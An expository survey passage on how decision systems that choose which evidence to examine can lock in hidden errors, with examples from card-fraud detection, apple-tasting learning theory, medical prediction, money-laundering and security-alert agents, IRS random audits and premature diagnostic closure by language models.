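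The bank can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that 10% of purchases at a certain kind of shop are fraudulent, but the agent opens the first 20 histories and finds no fraud, which would happen about 12% of the time. If the agent concludes that these purchases are safe, it will label them all "routine", open no more histories and never revise its estimate. An agent that overestimates the risk tends to correct its error, because it keeps opening histories and finds that most of the payments are honest. Over time, the remaining mistakes are mostly underestimates of fraud.

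A learner that follows its best guess doesn't always get stuck. Slivkins and colleagues prove that it succeeds in the long run when the payoff from a bad option is enough to reveal that it is bad. If the bank knew from some other source that 2% of payments are fraudulent, it could infer from finding only 160 frauds in 10,000 payments that it had missed 40. Varied cases can also help. The agent might flag large purchases at electronics shops because of their size, find a lot of fraud, and learn to suspect small purchases there too. This depends on the learner using the right kind of model. Slivkins and colleagues find that failure is common in many standard settings, though the chance of getting stuck in any one run may be small.

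Occasional random checks keep the error from becoming permanent, because the system continues to collect evidence even where its estimate is low. If the shops in the example make 1,000 sales a month and the bank opens 5% of the histories at random, it will examine about 50. The chance that it finds no fraud among them is about 0.5%, and it will examine about 50 more the next month.

More refined methods investigate more often when the learner knows less. Under *Thompson sampling*, which Grant and Leslie recommend, the learner picks a belief at random, in proportion to how probable each belief is given its data, and acts as though that belief were true. The learner investigates often when it has little data, because the plausible beliefs vary widely, and rarely once it has a lot. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, reaches a similar conclusion for decisions such as lending,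 where only an approval reveals the outcome. The best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Most random checks find nothing, so checking wastes effort. Suppose that exactly one of a vast number of kinds of payment is fraudulent, and the learner checks each payment with probability q. Over T payments, it makes about qT fruitless checks. It also misses about 1/q frauds before a check catches one and reveals which kind is bad. The total number of fruitless checks and missed frauds is smallest when q is 1/√T. For 10,000 payments, that means checking 1% of them, for about 100 fruitless checks and 100 misses.

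*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the unavoidable number of mistakes always grows at one of three rates if one of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right. The paper counts a fruitless check and a missed fraud as one mistake each, and assumes that an opponent chooses the cases.

| Mistakes over T rounds | When this rate applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
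| Constant | A fixed number of fruitless checks would settle every doubt | All kinds of payment but one are fraudulent |
| Proportional to √T | Fruitless checks could go on indefinitely, but a learner who always heard the truth would make a limited number of mistakes | Only one kind of payment is fraudulent |
| Proportional to T | Even a learner who always heard the truth could keep making mistakes | Every payment above some exact, unknown amount is fraudulent |

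The first example is easy because the learner can predict fraud every time, and its first mistake reveals the one honest kind of payment. Real fraud is closer to the second example, since it is rare and could turn up almost anywhere. If total mistakes grow with √T, the error rate still falls steadily. Two hundred mistakes in 10,000 payments is 2%, and the same formula gives 0.2% for a million. A learner stuck on a wrong guess keeps the same error rate no matter how many payments it processes.

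In practice, no rule predicts fraud perfectly. Raman and colleagues show that in such cases, for any learnable set of rules, the number of extra mistakes a good learner makes compared with the best rule in the set grows roughly with the square root of the number of predictions.

Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that checks can follow a planned schedule instead of being random. In a simple case, the learner clears √T payments that fit a suspect pattern, then checks the next one. When some rule is exactly right, a planned schedule leads to at most slightly more mistakes than random checking. The gap can be much larger when even the best rule makes errors, which favors random checks for fraud.

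All these results assume that the learner can't control the order in which cases arrive. In November 2026, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami worked out in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* what changes when the learner has all the cases in front of it and chooses which to judge next. They give the example of a company choosing whom to interview from a stack of job applications. A bank reviewing yesterday's payments would be in a similar position, unlike one that has to approve each payment as it arrives.

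Choosing the order makes some impossible problems easy. If every payment above an unknown amount is fraudulent, the bank can start with the largest and work down. The first honest payment shows that all the smaller ones are honest too, so the bank makes only one mistake. Devale and colleagues also find a fourth rate, between constant and √T, at which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

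Choosing the order helps much less when fraud could be anywhere. Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments, 100 each of 100 kinds, and either one whole kind is fraudulent or none is. The bank can check one payment of each kind, which may mean 100 fruitless checks, or it can skip some kinds and risk missing 100 frauds. No order is better than another, because nothing distinguishes the kinds beforehand. Devale and colleagues' proof implies that any strategy will average at least 66 mistakes in the worst case.

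### Self-confirming and self-fulfilling

In every example so far, the system's beliefs don't change the facts. The $140 payment is fraudulent under either label, and anyone who opened the history could find that out. The agent's belief is *self-confirming* because the evidence against it stays hidden. A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if acting on it makes it come true, so even someone who later checked every record would find it correct.

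*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer of its patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

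In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of those survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. When the hospital treated everybody, the model's measured accuracy, given as the area under the curve, was 0.60. Under the new policy it rises to 0.68 because more patients die as the model predicted, which widens the survival gap between the two groups from 20 percentage points to 35.

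Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result isn't a fluke. If a treatment helps every group, or at least harms none, and a hospital that used to treat all patients or none starts reserving it for patients with good forecasts, the area under the curve can't fall. The area can also rise or fall when a model does good, so the direction of the change alone doesn't show whether patients benefited. Interpreting the change requires knowing the old treatment policy and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome.

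A *calibration* check tests whether forecasts match outcomes, such as whether 40% of patients with a 40% forecast survive. It would reveal a change in this example, because survival has dropped to 25%. But a model that saved lives would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can remain calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes treatment only where treatment has no effect. Retraining the model on the new data would make matters worse. It would restore calibration by lowering the forecast for fast-growing tumors to 25%, but the harm would then be attributed to the disease.

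The mathematics covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment and one change of policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing such a model in a trial that gives it to a random subset of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Random checks of records would be enough to test a self-confirming belief, but here the records are accurate, and the hospital needs to know what would have happened under a different decision.

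Some predictions are both self-fulfilling and self-confirming. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, imagines patients in a coma whose brain tests suggest that they won't recover, so doctors withdraw life support and the patients die. One of them, Blake, would have recovered with continued treatment. The prediction was self-fulfilling for Blake because acting on it prevented the recovery. It was also self-confirming because the withdrawal ended the only observation that could have exposed the mistake. Another patient, Avery, would have died anyway, but withdrawing life support still removed the evidence that would have shown whether the prediction was correct.

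Mertens counts both cases as self-fulfilling, since the withdrawal was the immediate cause of both deaths. That stretches the usual meaning of the term, but it makes sense to treat the cases together because both files contain a poor prognosis followed by a death, and nobody can tell afterwards which patient was Blake. A system trained on these files would count both as correct predictions.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would keep the system from treating Blake's death as proof, but it can't show what continued treatment would have done. To learn that, the hospital needs data on patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast.

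### When outside signals correct the system

One objection is that a steady supply of complaints will eventually correct a mistaken belief, as long as the system learns from them. Cardholders read their statements and dispute charges they didn't make, so the bank doesn't depend entirely on its agent's lookups. If cardholders dispute one in four missed frauds, the bank can expect a complaint after about four missed frauds of a given kind.

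That supply has to meet several conditions. People must be able to notice the harm and report it even when the system has cleared the case. Some frauds, such as small charges that look like a forgotten subscription, may go unnoticed and never produce a complaint, so the agent's error about them can last indefinitely. The bank must also connect each complaint to the original payment and feed it back into training or memory soon enough to matter. Finally, there must still be someone who can complain, a condition that Blake's case does not meet.

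An outside signal, like a second model that reads the same records, is little help if it fails in the same circumstances as the system. Residents' reports to the police have a related weakness. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that people's reporting habits differ, so even a system that uses only their reports can misjudge where crime happens.

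Complaints can also correct the error only partly. If cardholders dispute a quarter of the missed frauds and the bank treats every undisputed payment as honest, it will estimate the fraud rate among cleared payments at 0.11% instead of 0.43%. At $500 per missed fraud, and ignoring false alarms, opening one of those histories then appears to be worth about 51 cents instead of $2.03. If a lookup costs $1, the bank will keep the gate closed when it should open it. The bank could fix the estimate by multiplying the complaints by four, but it can't know to use four without first finding out how many frauds nobody disputed.

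## Fraud detection and security alerts

Card-fraud systems had most parts of the payments example in place long before language models arrived. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system with five layers, based on the one their industrial partner used every day:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
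2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are plainly fraudulent. They have to work in real time, so they don't use the card's history.
3. The system authorizes everything else, then adds summaries of the cardholder's past behavior, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase. Rules written by investigators turn these into a fraud score.
4. A statistical model trained on past cases gives its own score.
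5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and label each payment fraudulent or genuine.

This system computes history summaries for every authorized payment, and the score only decides whether anybody calls the customer. An agent that has to flag a payment before it can open the history is worse in this respect, because it must decide what to flag without seeing the history.

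Investigators can make only so many calls, so the system sends them a fixed number of the day's riskiest payments. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) set this alert budget at 100 a day for the payment company Worldline. The data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used average about 68,000 payments a day. At the fraud rate of roughly 0.2% that Carcillo and colleagues report, such a day would contain about 137 frauds. Even if all 100 alerts were correct, they might not cover every fraud, although one call can expose several on the same card. Because the budget is fixed, the risk score needed to prompt a call rises during a wave of fraud, and the system leaves more frauds unchecked.

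Investigators label very few payments, and their labels arrive within a day or so. Cardholders dispute some of the others weeks later. After a set period, perhaps a month, the fraud detection system counts every undisputed payment as genuine and adds it to the training data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues acknowledge that these payments include frauds that the system missed and the cardholder never noticed.

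A recommended approach is to train one model on investigators' recent labels and another on the older data, then combine their scores. This keeps millions of old labels from outweighing the few recent ones, which helps when thieves change their methods, but it doesn't help with frauds that nobody reported.

Carcillo and colleagues write that it would be impractical for a working system to choose its calls entirely at random. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 100 random calls a day would find one fraud every five days. They study systems that use most of their calls to check the riskiest payments and the rest to check payments whose labels might improve the model. They also consider a shortcut that labels a batch of unchecked payments as genuine without calling anybody. Each of those labels is very likely to be right, but the unchecked payments include every fraud that the system has missed.

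Automatic blocking also makes it hard to check decisions about the payments rated most likely to be fraudulent. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at the travel site Booking.com, point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a blocked purchase can't produce a later fraud report from the card issuer. If the software blocks an honest customer who then gives up, the company may never learn of the mistake. A company can therefore be left not knowing whether it was right about the payments it was surest were honest or the ones it was surest were fraudulent. Tax and colleagues suggest keeping a control group or another unbiased source of data to fill the gap.

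### Fraud that nobody reports

The owner of a stolen card may eventually spot the fraud on a statement, but money laundering has no equivalent check. A customer who moves criminal money through an account won't complain to the bank, and the people harmed by the original crime may not know that the account exists. The police or another bank may send a warning, but a month without complaints is almost no evidence that the customer is honest. If the bank in the payments example were looking for laundering, its 40 misses might produce no disputes.

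Some frauds against a company also leave nobody to complain. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes one at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company. Organizers created thousands of fake passengers, who used discount codes to take nearly free trips with complicit drivers. Everybody involved in a trip profited at Grab's expense.

Fake accounts are easy to create in bulk, but each merchant or driver through whom the money leaves the platform has to pass identity checks, so fraud organizers reuse a few of them. He and Loh's detection method relies on this reuse. It calculates what share of each merchant's customers show a weak sign of fraud, such as a tampered phone. One tampered phone means little, but if 990 of a merchant's 1,000 payments came from tampered phones, that would be hard to explain innocently. The method checks every user for the sign,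 so nobody has to suspect a particular user first.

They tried it on past data from a second scheme, in which thieves loaded stolen cards into fake accounts and spent the money at colluding merchants. On one day's data, the method flagged 466 users at seven merchants. Only 81 were on the police list of confirmed fraudsters, so the method's precision, the share of flags that were right, appeared to be 17%. But the police list had stopped growing partway through the scheme. He and Loh picked 20 of the other 385 users at random and looked up what had happened to them about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. From this sample, they estimate the true precision was at least 87%.

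Grab's staff deactivated those accounts, many of them in later fraud cases, so the deactivations aren't fully independent evidence of what the users were doing that day. He and Loh also don't report how many unflagged accounts Grab closed over the same period. Even so, if half of the 385 had been honest and kept their accounts, the chance that all 20 drawn were deactivated would be about one in a million.

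The follow-up covered only users whom the method had flagged, so it corrected the count of false alarms but didn't measure misses. The police list contained about 145 fraudsters, 64 of whom didn't show the sign of a tampered phone. He and Loh report that the method caught 56% of the known fraudsters and 100% of those who showed the sign. The 100% figure leaves out the people the method couldn't detect, much as the bank's files left out the frauds its agent had cleared. Even the 56% figure covers only fraudsters the police already knew about.

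### Agents that start from an alert

Language-model agents are taking over some of the investigators' work at the end of this pipeline. They can search far more freely than the agent in the payments example, but only after an earlier stage passes them a case.

*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents that investigates card-fraud alerts. One agent plans each step, another writes code to query the transaction database, and a third reads the resulting charts. The investigation ends when the planning agent judges that further inquiry is unlikely to change its assessment. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the agent's guess about records it hasn't read. A final agent gives a verdict based on the written report.

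In one test, the team of agents judged 500 transactions from a synthetic dataset, half of them fraudulent. It caught 246 of the 250 frauds and wrongly judged about six of the 250 honest payments to be fraudulent. Shuster and colleagues say this sample mirrors the random reviews done by real fraud departments. But only about 0.5% of the full dataset is fraudulent, so 500 random transactions would contain two or three frauds. If the agents' error rates stayed the same on ordinary transactions, only about 18% of the payments they judged fraudulent would actually be so.

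A second test was closer to how a bank might use the agents. Shuster and colleagues ran an existing fraud detector on about half a million transactions, then gave the agents the 1,500 whose scores were closest to the detector's threshold. The share of frauds caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on another. That is a good improvement from reviewing 0.3% of the transactions, but the agents caught only about a fifth of the frauds the detector had missed on the first dataset and a third on the second. They never saw the frauds that the detector had confidently cleared. The researchers could count the remaining misses only because the data were synthetic and every transaction was correctly labeled. A bank with the same setup would see the improvement but would not know how many frauds it still missed.

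Investigating borderline cases is also a poor way to discover new kinds of fraud. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that checking uncertain cases helps a model adapt to changes near its decision boundary, while random checks work better for changes far from it. A new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary shopping will probably be far from the boundary. The agents are also too expensive to run on everything, since a single investigation with charts used more than 200,000 tokens on average.

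*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each money-laundering alert. Before the model reads anything, software selects evidence by customer, time window and the type of rule that raised the alert. The alerting stage therefore helps determine which evidence the model sees, as well as which cases it reviews. The model must cite an item of evidence for each main claim. The system then changes a fact, for example by deleting a payment to a high-risk company, and checks whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

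On synthetic data, 98% of the citations were valid. But the system's decisions about which alerts to escalate scored only 0.62 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases caught. An auditor could trace nearly every statement in a report to its source and still be reading a wrong recommendation. Checking citations also can't reveal a relevant record that the system never gathered, and none of these tests covers laundering that raised no alert.

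*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 24 cryptocurrency security incidents with about five million transfers. An agent starts with a few known transfers, chooses which accounts to follow and decides when to stop. The researchers record everything its queries return, so they can distinguish transfers it never fetched from those it fetched but failed to recognize. An agent using GPT-6 Astra fetched 84.7% of the relevant transfers on average, and 80.8% of the transfers in its final answers were correct. It never fetched the remaining 15% or so of relevant transfers, even though nothing barred it from looking for them.

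Each of those incidents was already public knowledge. The underlying data come from researchers who had traced funds from public reports and known addresses. Drug money that nobody had linked to a crime couldn't appear in such a benchmark. If an agent correctly follows a branch that the original investigators missed and left unlabeled, the scoring counts it as an error.

Banks also have to check customers against sanctions lists. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), a fixed name-matching program raises the alerts, and language models decide whether there is clear evidence that the customer isn't the listed person. Almost all such alerts are false, so the potential savings are large. But if the program fails to match a different spelling of a listed name, the customer's case never reaches a model. From July 2027, EU rules will require "meaningful human intervention"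 when banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. A person who reviews only the alerts will also miss customers the program failed to flag.

### Five designs that closed real attacks

Security teams also face many alerts, and a closed alert may never get a second look. ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built from 1,247 security alerts, recorded what agents searched for before they closed each one. It replays four days of recorded network activity that include an attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from guessing directory names on a web server and 94 from scanning the blogging software WordPress for weaknesses, both part of the attackers' early exploration. Five agent designs used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

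| Design | Procedure | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches, then decides | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
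| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Every design used fewer searches on average than it was allowed, so the agents mostly stopped before reaching the limit. The simplest design missed the fewest attacks and used the least computing, about 5,000 tokens per alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than 33,000 tokens per alert and missed the most attacks.

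ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The other designs showed the same pattern, and four of the five closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing. An empty result shows only that that search found no match, perhaps because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole set, so closing alerts this way was no safer than closing them at random. The practice still looked sound because 937 of the closures were correct.

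More searching didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some attacks may leave fewer traces, which would make them harder both to find and to recognize. But on 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79, so ReAct did worse overall mainly because it ended up with no records more often.

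When Self-Refine reviewed its own verdicts, it changed 95 of them, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly shifted toward reporting attacks, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly dismissed real attacks it had already identified, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. Of Self-Refine's 95 changes, 74 happened without any new record, so the agent had usually just reinterpreted what it had already read.

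None of the five designs consistently looked harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though closing one by mistake can let an attack continue, while escalating one by mistake wastes an analyst's time. Counting only searches that returned something, ReAct averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

Most of the missed attacks were detectable with the tools provided. Only 26 of the 225 attacks escaped all five designs. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch the other 199, or 88%. It would also send 143 harmless alerts to analysts, who would have to review about 27% of all alerts.

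### What AIDA changed

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, the system of separate proposer, challenger and judge that reduced the misses to 7 out of 225. It has four components:

- The *Strategist* decides what evidence to look for and commits to a proposed verdict.
- The *Executor* is ordinary software that runs the searches. It records separately whether a search found something, found nothing or failed.
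- The *Adversary* sees the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if something important is missing.
- The *Judge* makes the final decision or orders another round of searching. To close an alert, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search.

AIDA searched more when a mistake would matter more, averaging 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It always retrieved at least one record before deciding an attack alert. Each alert cost about $0.11, compared with $0.02 to $0.11 for the simpler designs.

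AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than the simpler designs did, but 18.0% of alerts were attacks, so any system that caught them all would have had to send at least that many. Of the 230 alerts that AIDA escalated, 218 were real attacks. The simpler designs saved analysts' time largely by closing alerts that were real attacks. Attacks are much rarer in an ordinary security center, so most of the alerts escalated there would be false alarms. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, if one alert in 1,000 were an attack, analysts would get about 12 false alarms for each real attack.

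The debate between the agents probably doesn't explain the drop in misses. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round. All 31 times it overturned the Strategist, it correctly closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one.

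So the Strategist seems to be mainly responsible for catching attacks. Its instructions state that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, that it should try other searches when the first ones find little, and that a lack of supporting events doesn't make an alert harmless. This is encouraging for dealing with voluntary stops, because instructions are easy to change. But the Strategist also had a larger search budget than some of the simpler agents and received its evidence in a tidier form, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from those of the instructions.

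The instructions may also suit this attack particularly well. Under them, the agent should escalate when an alert contains the fingerprints of known attack tools, which is a good rule for web scanning. Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Only five attack alerts came from something other than directory guessing or WordPress scanning. AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two in which an attacker gained higher privileges, but five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion. In a second scenario with different attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20, but the researchers didn't run the simpler designs there. Results also varied by model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 in the smaller test, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attacks.

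All these figures count only attacks that set off an alert. AIDA and the simpler designs could examine only activity that the upstream detection rules had flagged, so an intruder who triggered no rule wouldn't count as a miss.

### Random audits of tax returns

Tax authorities face a similar choice between examining the most suspicious cases and finding out what they are missing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does both. Its *operational audits* target returns that a risk model scores highly. Its *research audits* cover about 15,000 returns a year, picked at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, however ordinary they look.

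*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) explains that the IRS trains its main risk model on random audits, not targeted ones. If the model underrates some kind of tax evasion, that evasion can still turn up in the next random sample, and the model can learn from it. The IRS also uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion. A bank that relies on investigated alerts has no comparable way to estimate its undetected fraud.

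The drawback is that many honest people are audited. The IRS has been doing fewer research audits and is under pressure to cut them further. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, therefore asked whether one set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and measure the total amount unpaid.

Researchers used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to stand in for the full population of taxpayers. Since the IRS had fully examined each of these returns, the researchers could test different ways of choosing which ones to audit and know what each would have found. A "greedy" method, which audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, did well at raising money. But its estimate of average underpayment across all taxpayers was substantially wrong, because it relied on a model trained on the selected returns to extrapolate to the rest. Even a small share of random audits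 greatly reduced the error, but didn't guarantee that the estimate would be right on average.

Their own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, does guarantee this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Predict the underpayment on every return.
2. Group returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. Choose a bin at random, giving the riskier bins a higher chance, then choose a return at random within it. Repeat until the audit budget runs out.
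4. Estimate the total with the same inverse weighting that corrects for unchecked payments.

The weighting makes the estimates less steady. If the agency audits 10 out of 900 low-risk returns, each audited return represents 90, so finding an additional $10,000 in one of them would raise the estimated total by $900,000. In the tests, Adaptive Bin Sampling raised about as much money as the other methods, but its estimates varied more. It has a setting that lets the agency accept less revenue in exchange for steadier estimates.

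Henderson and colleagues also found that the methods that raised the most revenue selected more high-income taxpayers for audit and fewer people whose returns needed no correction. This matters for the objection about honest taxpayers because a combined method can avoid some fruitless audits without giving up randomness. The IRS was using results from this and related research to update its selection methods.

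Random checks reveal only what the examiner can detect. Even line-by-line audits miss some hidden income, and the IRS adjusts its estimates for this. The problem is worse for money laundering, because a bank reviewing randomly chosen customers could not check its findings by phoning a cardholder or recalculating a tax return. An analyst could read a launderer's entire file and still record the customer as honest.

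## Medical decision support

Tests cost money and take time, and some carry risks, so doctors can't order every test for every patient. They sensibly choose tests based on the working diagnosis, the explanation that currently seems most likely. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One who suspects a blood clot in the lungs orders a CT scan of the vessels in the chest. The working diagnosis is therefore an earlier classification that controls which information gets looked up. Usually the doctor, or an AI system doing the same job, could order the other test but sees no reason to.

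Three terms from research on diagnostic error describe how this goes wrong. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) defines *anchoring* as holding on to the first hypothesis and *satisfaction of search* as stopping the search after finding one diagnosis. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines *premature closure* as committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. The three overlap, but an anchored doctor can ask many questions and still ask the wrong ones, and satisfaction of search can occur even when the first diagnosis is correct.

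### A three-week headache

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for simulated medical interviews, illustrates anchoring with two short dialogues. In both, a patient with giant cell arteritis tells an AI examiner about a headache that has lasted about three weeks. Without treatment, this inflammation of the arteries can cause permanent blindness in both eyes.

In the first dialogue, the examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the examiner reaches the right diagnosis. In the second, the examiner immediately suspects a migraine or tension headache. It asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

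Nothing in the second dialogue contradicts that diagnosis. Many people with arteritis are also stressed or spend all day at a screen, so the answers would probably have fitted a tension headache either way. The file doesn't mention jaw pain, and a doctor who reads it later may assume that the patient had none. The examiner skipped the questions because it suspected a tension headache, but the first dialogue shows that the answers would have changed its diagnosis. That evidence will now emerge only if the patient happens to mention the jaw or somebody else examines the patient.

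These dialogues are illustrations, so they don't show how often models make this mistake. Chouayfati and colleagues suggest spotting it by matching each question to the diseases whose symptoms it covers. In the second dialogue, the questions match migraine and none match arteritis.

### Answering before the evidence arrives

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured premature closure on a large scale. Their benchmark, MedEVM, contains 1,050 cases from published case reports, each split into about 26 findings on average. A model receives ten possible diagnoses, then the findings one at a time in the order of the original report. After each finding, it can wait for the next or submit a diagnosis, which ends the case.

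Each case has a marked point, the first finding at which the evidence rules out every diagnosis but the right one. Three leading AI models marked this point independently, and the researchers kept a case only if all three chose the same finding. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then checked a sample of 200 cases and, by majority vote, accepted the annotations in 94% of them. On average, the marked point was about the 21st finding.

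The nine models tested behaved very differently. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, submitted a diagnosis before the marked point in 99.1% of cases, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 15.8%. But in roughly a third of cases, the two Kimi models and DeepSeek V4 Flash read every finding and never answered. Where the marked point falls is partly a matter of judgment, but even with two findings of leeway, the models still submitted early in 9.4% to 96.0% of cases.

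To measure the effect of stopping early, Feng and colleagues took the cases that each model had answered early and got wrong. They gave the same model the evidence up to the marked point, in a fresh conversation, and measured which of the ten diagnoses it now gave the highest probability. This was the right diagnosis in 49.2% to 78.4% of the cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model could identify the right diagnosis when given the evidence it had missed by stopping early. However, these percentages are based on the model's internal probabilities, not on diagnoses it submitted.

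A second experiment did use submitted diagnoses. The researchers reran every case that a model had answered early, including those it got right, and blocked any diagnosis submitted before the marked point. They gave the model the next finding instead and removed the blocked answer from its history. After the marked point, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 32.6% to 62.3% on its 371 early cases. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of cases changed from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one or none. The gain over all 1,050 cases depended on how often a model had answered early, and ranged from 5.3 points for the Kimi models to 44.9 for Qwen3-8B.

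Feng and colleagues call this intervention Natural Gate. It blocks a verdict until the evidence is available, the reverse of the bank's payments gate, which cuts off access to evidence after the agent reaches a verdict. A hospital couldn't use Natural Gate as it stands, because the software needs the location of the marked point, and nobody can mark that point without knowing the right diagnosis.

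Seven of the models could run in a mode that reasons at length before each action. In that mode, they submitted early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell for every model except Qwen3-8B, which already answered almost everything early without it. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, early submissions rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The experiment doesn't explain why, but a long argument from a few findings may make a guess look better supported than it is.

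The order of the findings also mattered, as one would expect if models anchor on what they see first. Shuffling the findings before the marked point changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. Early stopping probably explains much of this, because when a model reached the marked point under both orders, the outcome differed only 3.6% to 20.6% of the time. In another test, the researchers planted an early finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in either a weak or a strong version. Even after seeing all the genuine evidence, models given the strong version assigned the wrong diagnosis 4.4 to 12.5 points more probability than models given the weak one.

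MedEVM tests when a model chooses to answer, but not how it investigates. The models could only wait or answer, and the next finding was the same whatever they suspected, so they couldn't direct the investigation toward a favored diagnosis as the headache examiner did. Waiting also had no penalty, and the decisive finding was certain to arrive. A real patient may get worse during the wait, and the decisive test won't happen unless somebody orders it.

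### Separating the proposal from the decision

Feng and colleagues also built a *harness*, software that controls what a model sees and when its answer counts. It treats a diagnosis as a proposal that needs approval:

1. The software adds each new finding to the patient's record. It also retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart, from a library that the researchers compiled from other case reports.
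2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. The reviewer explains which findings favor this diagnosis over its rivals, quotes them, and names any missing information that could change the choice.
4. Ordinary software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record.
5. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, finds no important gap and has quoted correctly. Otherwise the next finding arrives and the process repeats.

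Accuracy rose with the harness for all five models tested, by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the model alone, then with the harness. Unanswered cases count as errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
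| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
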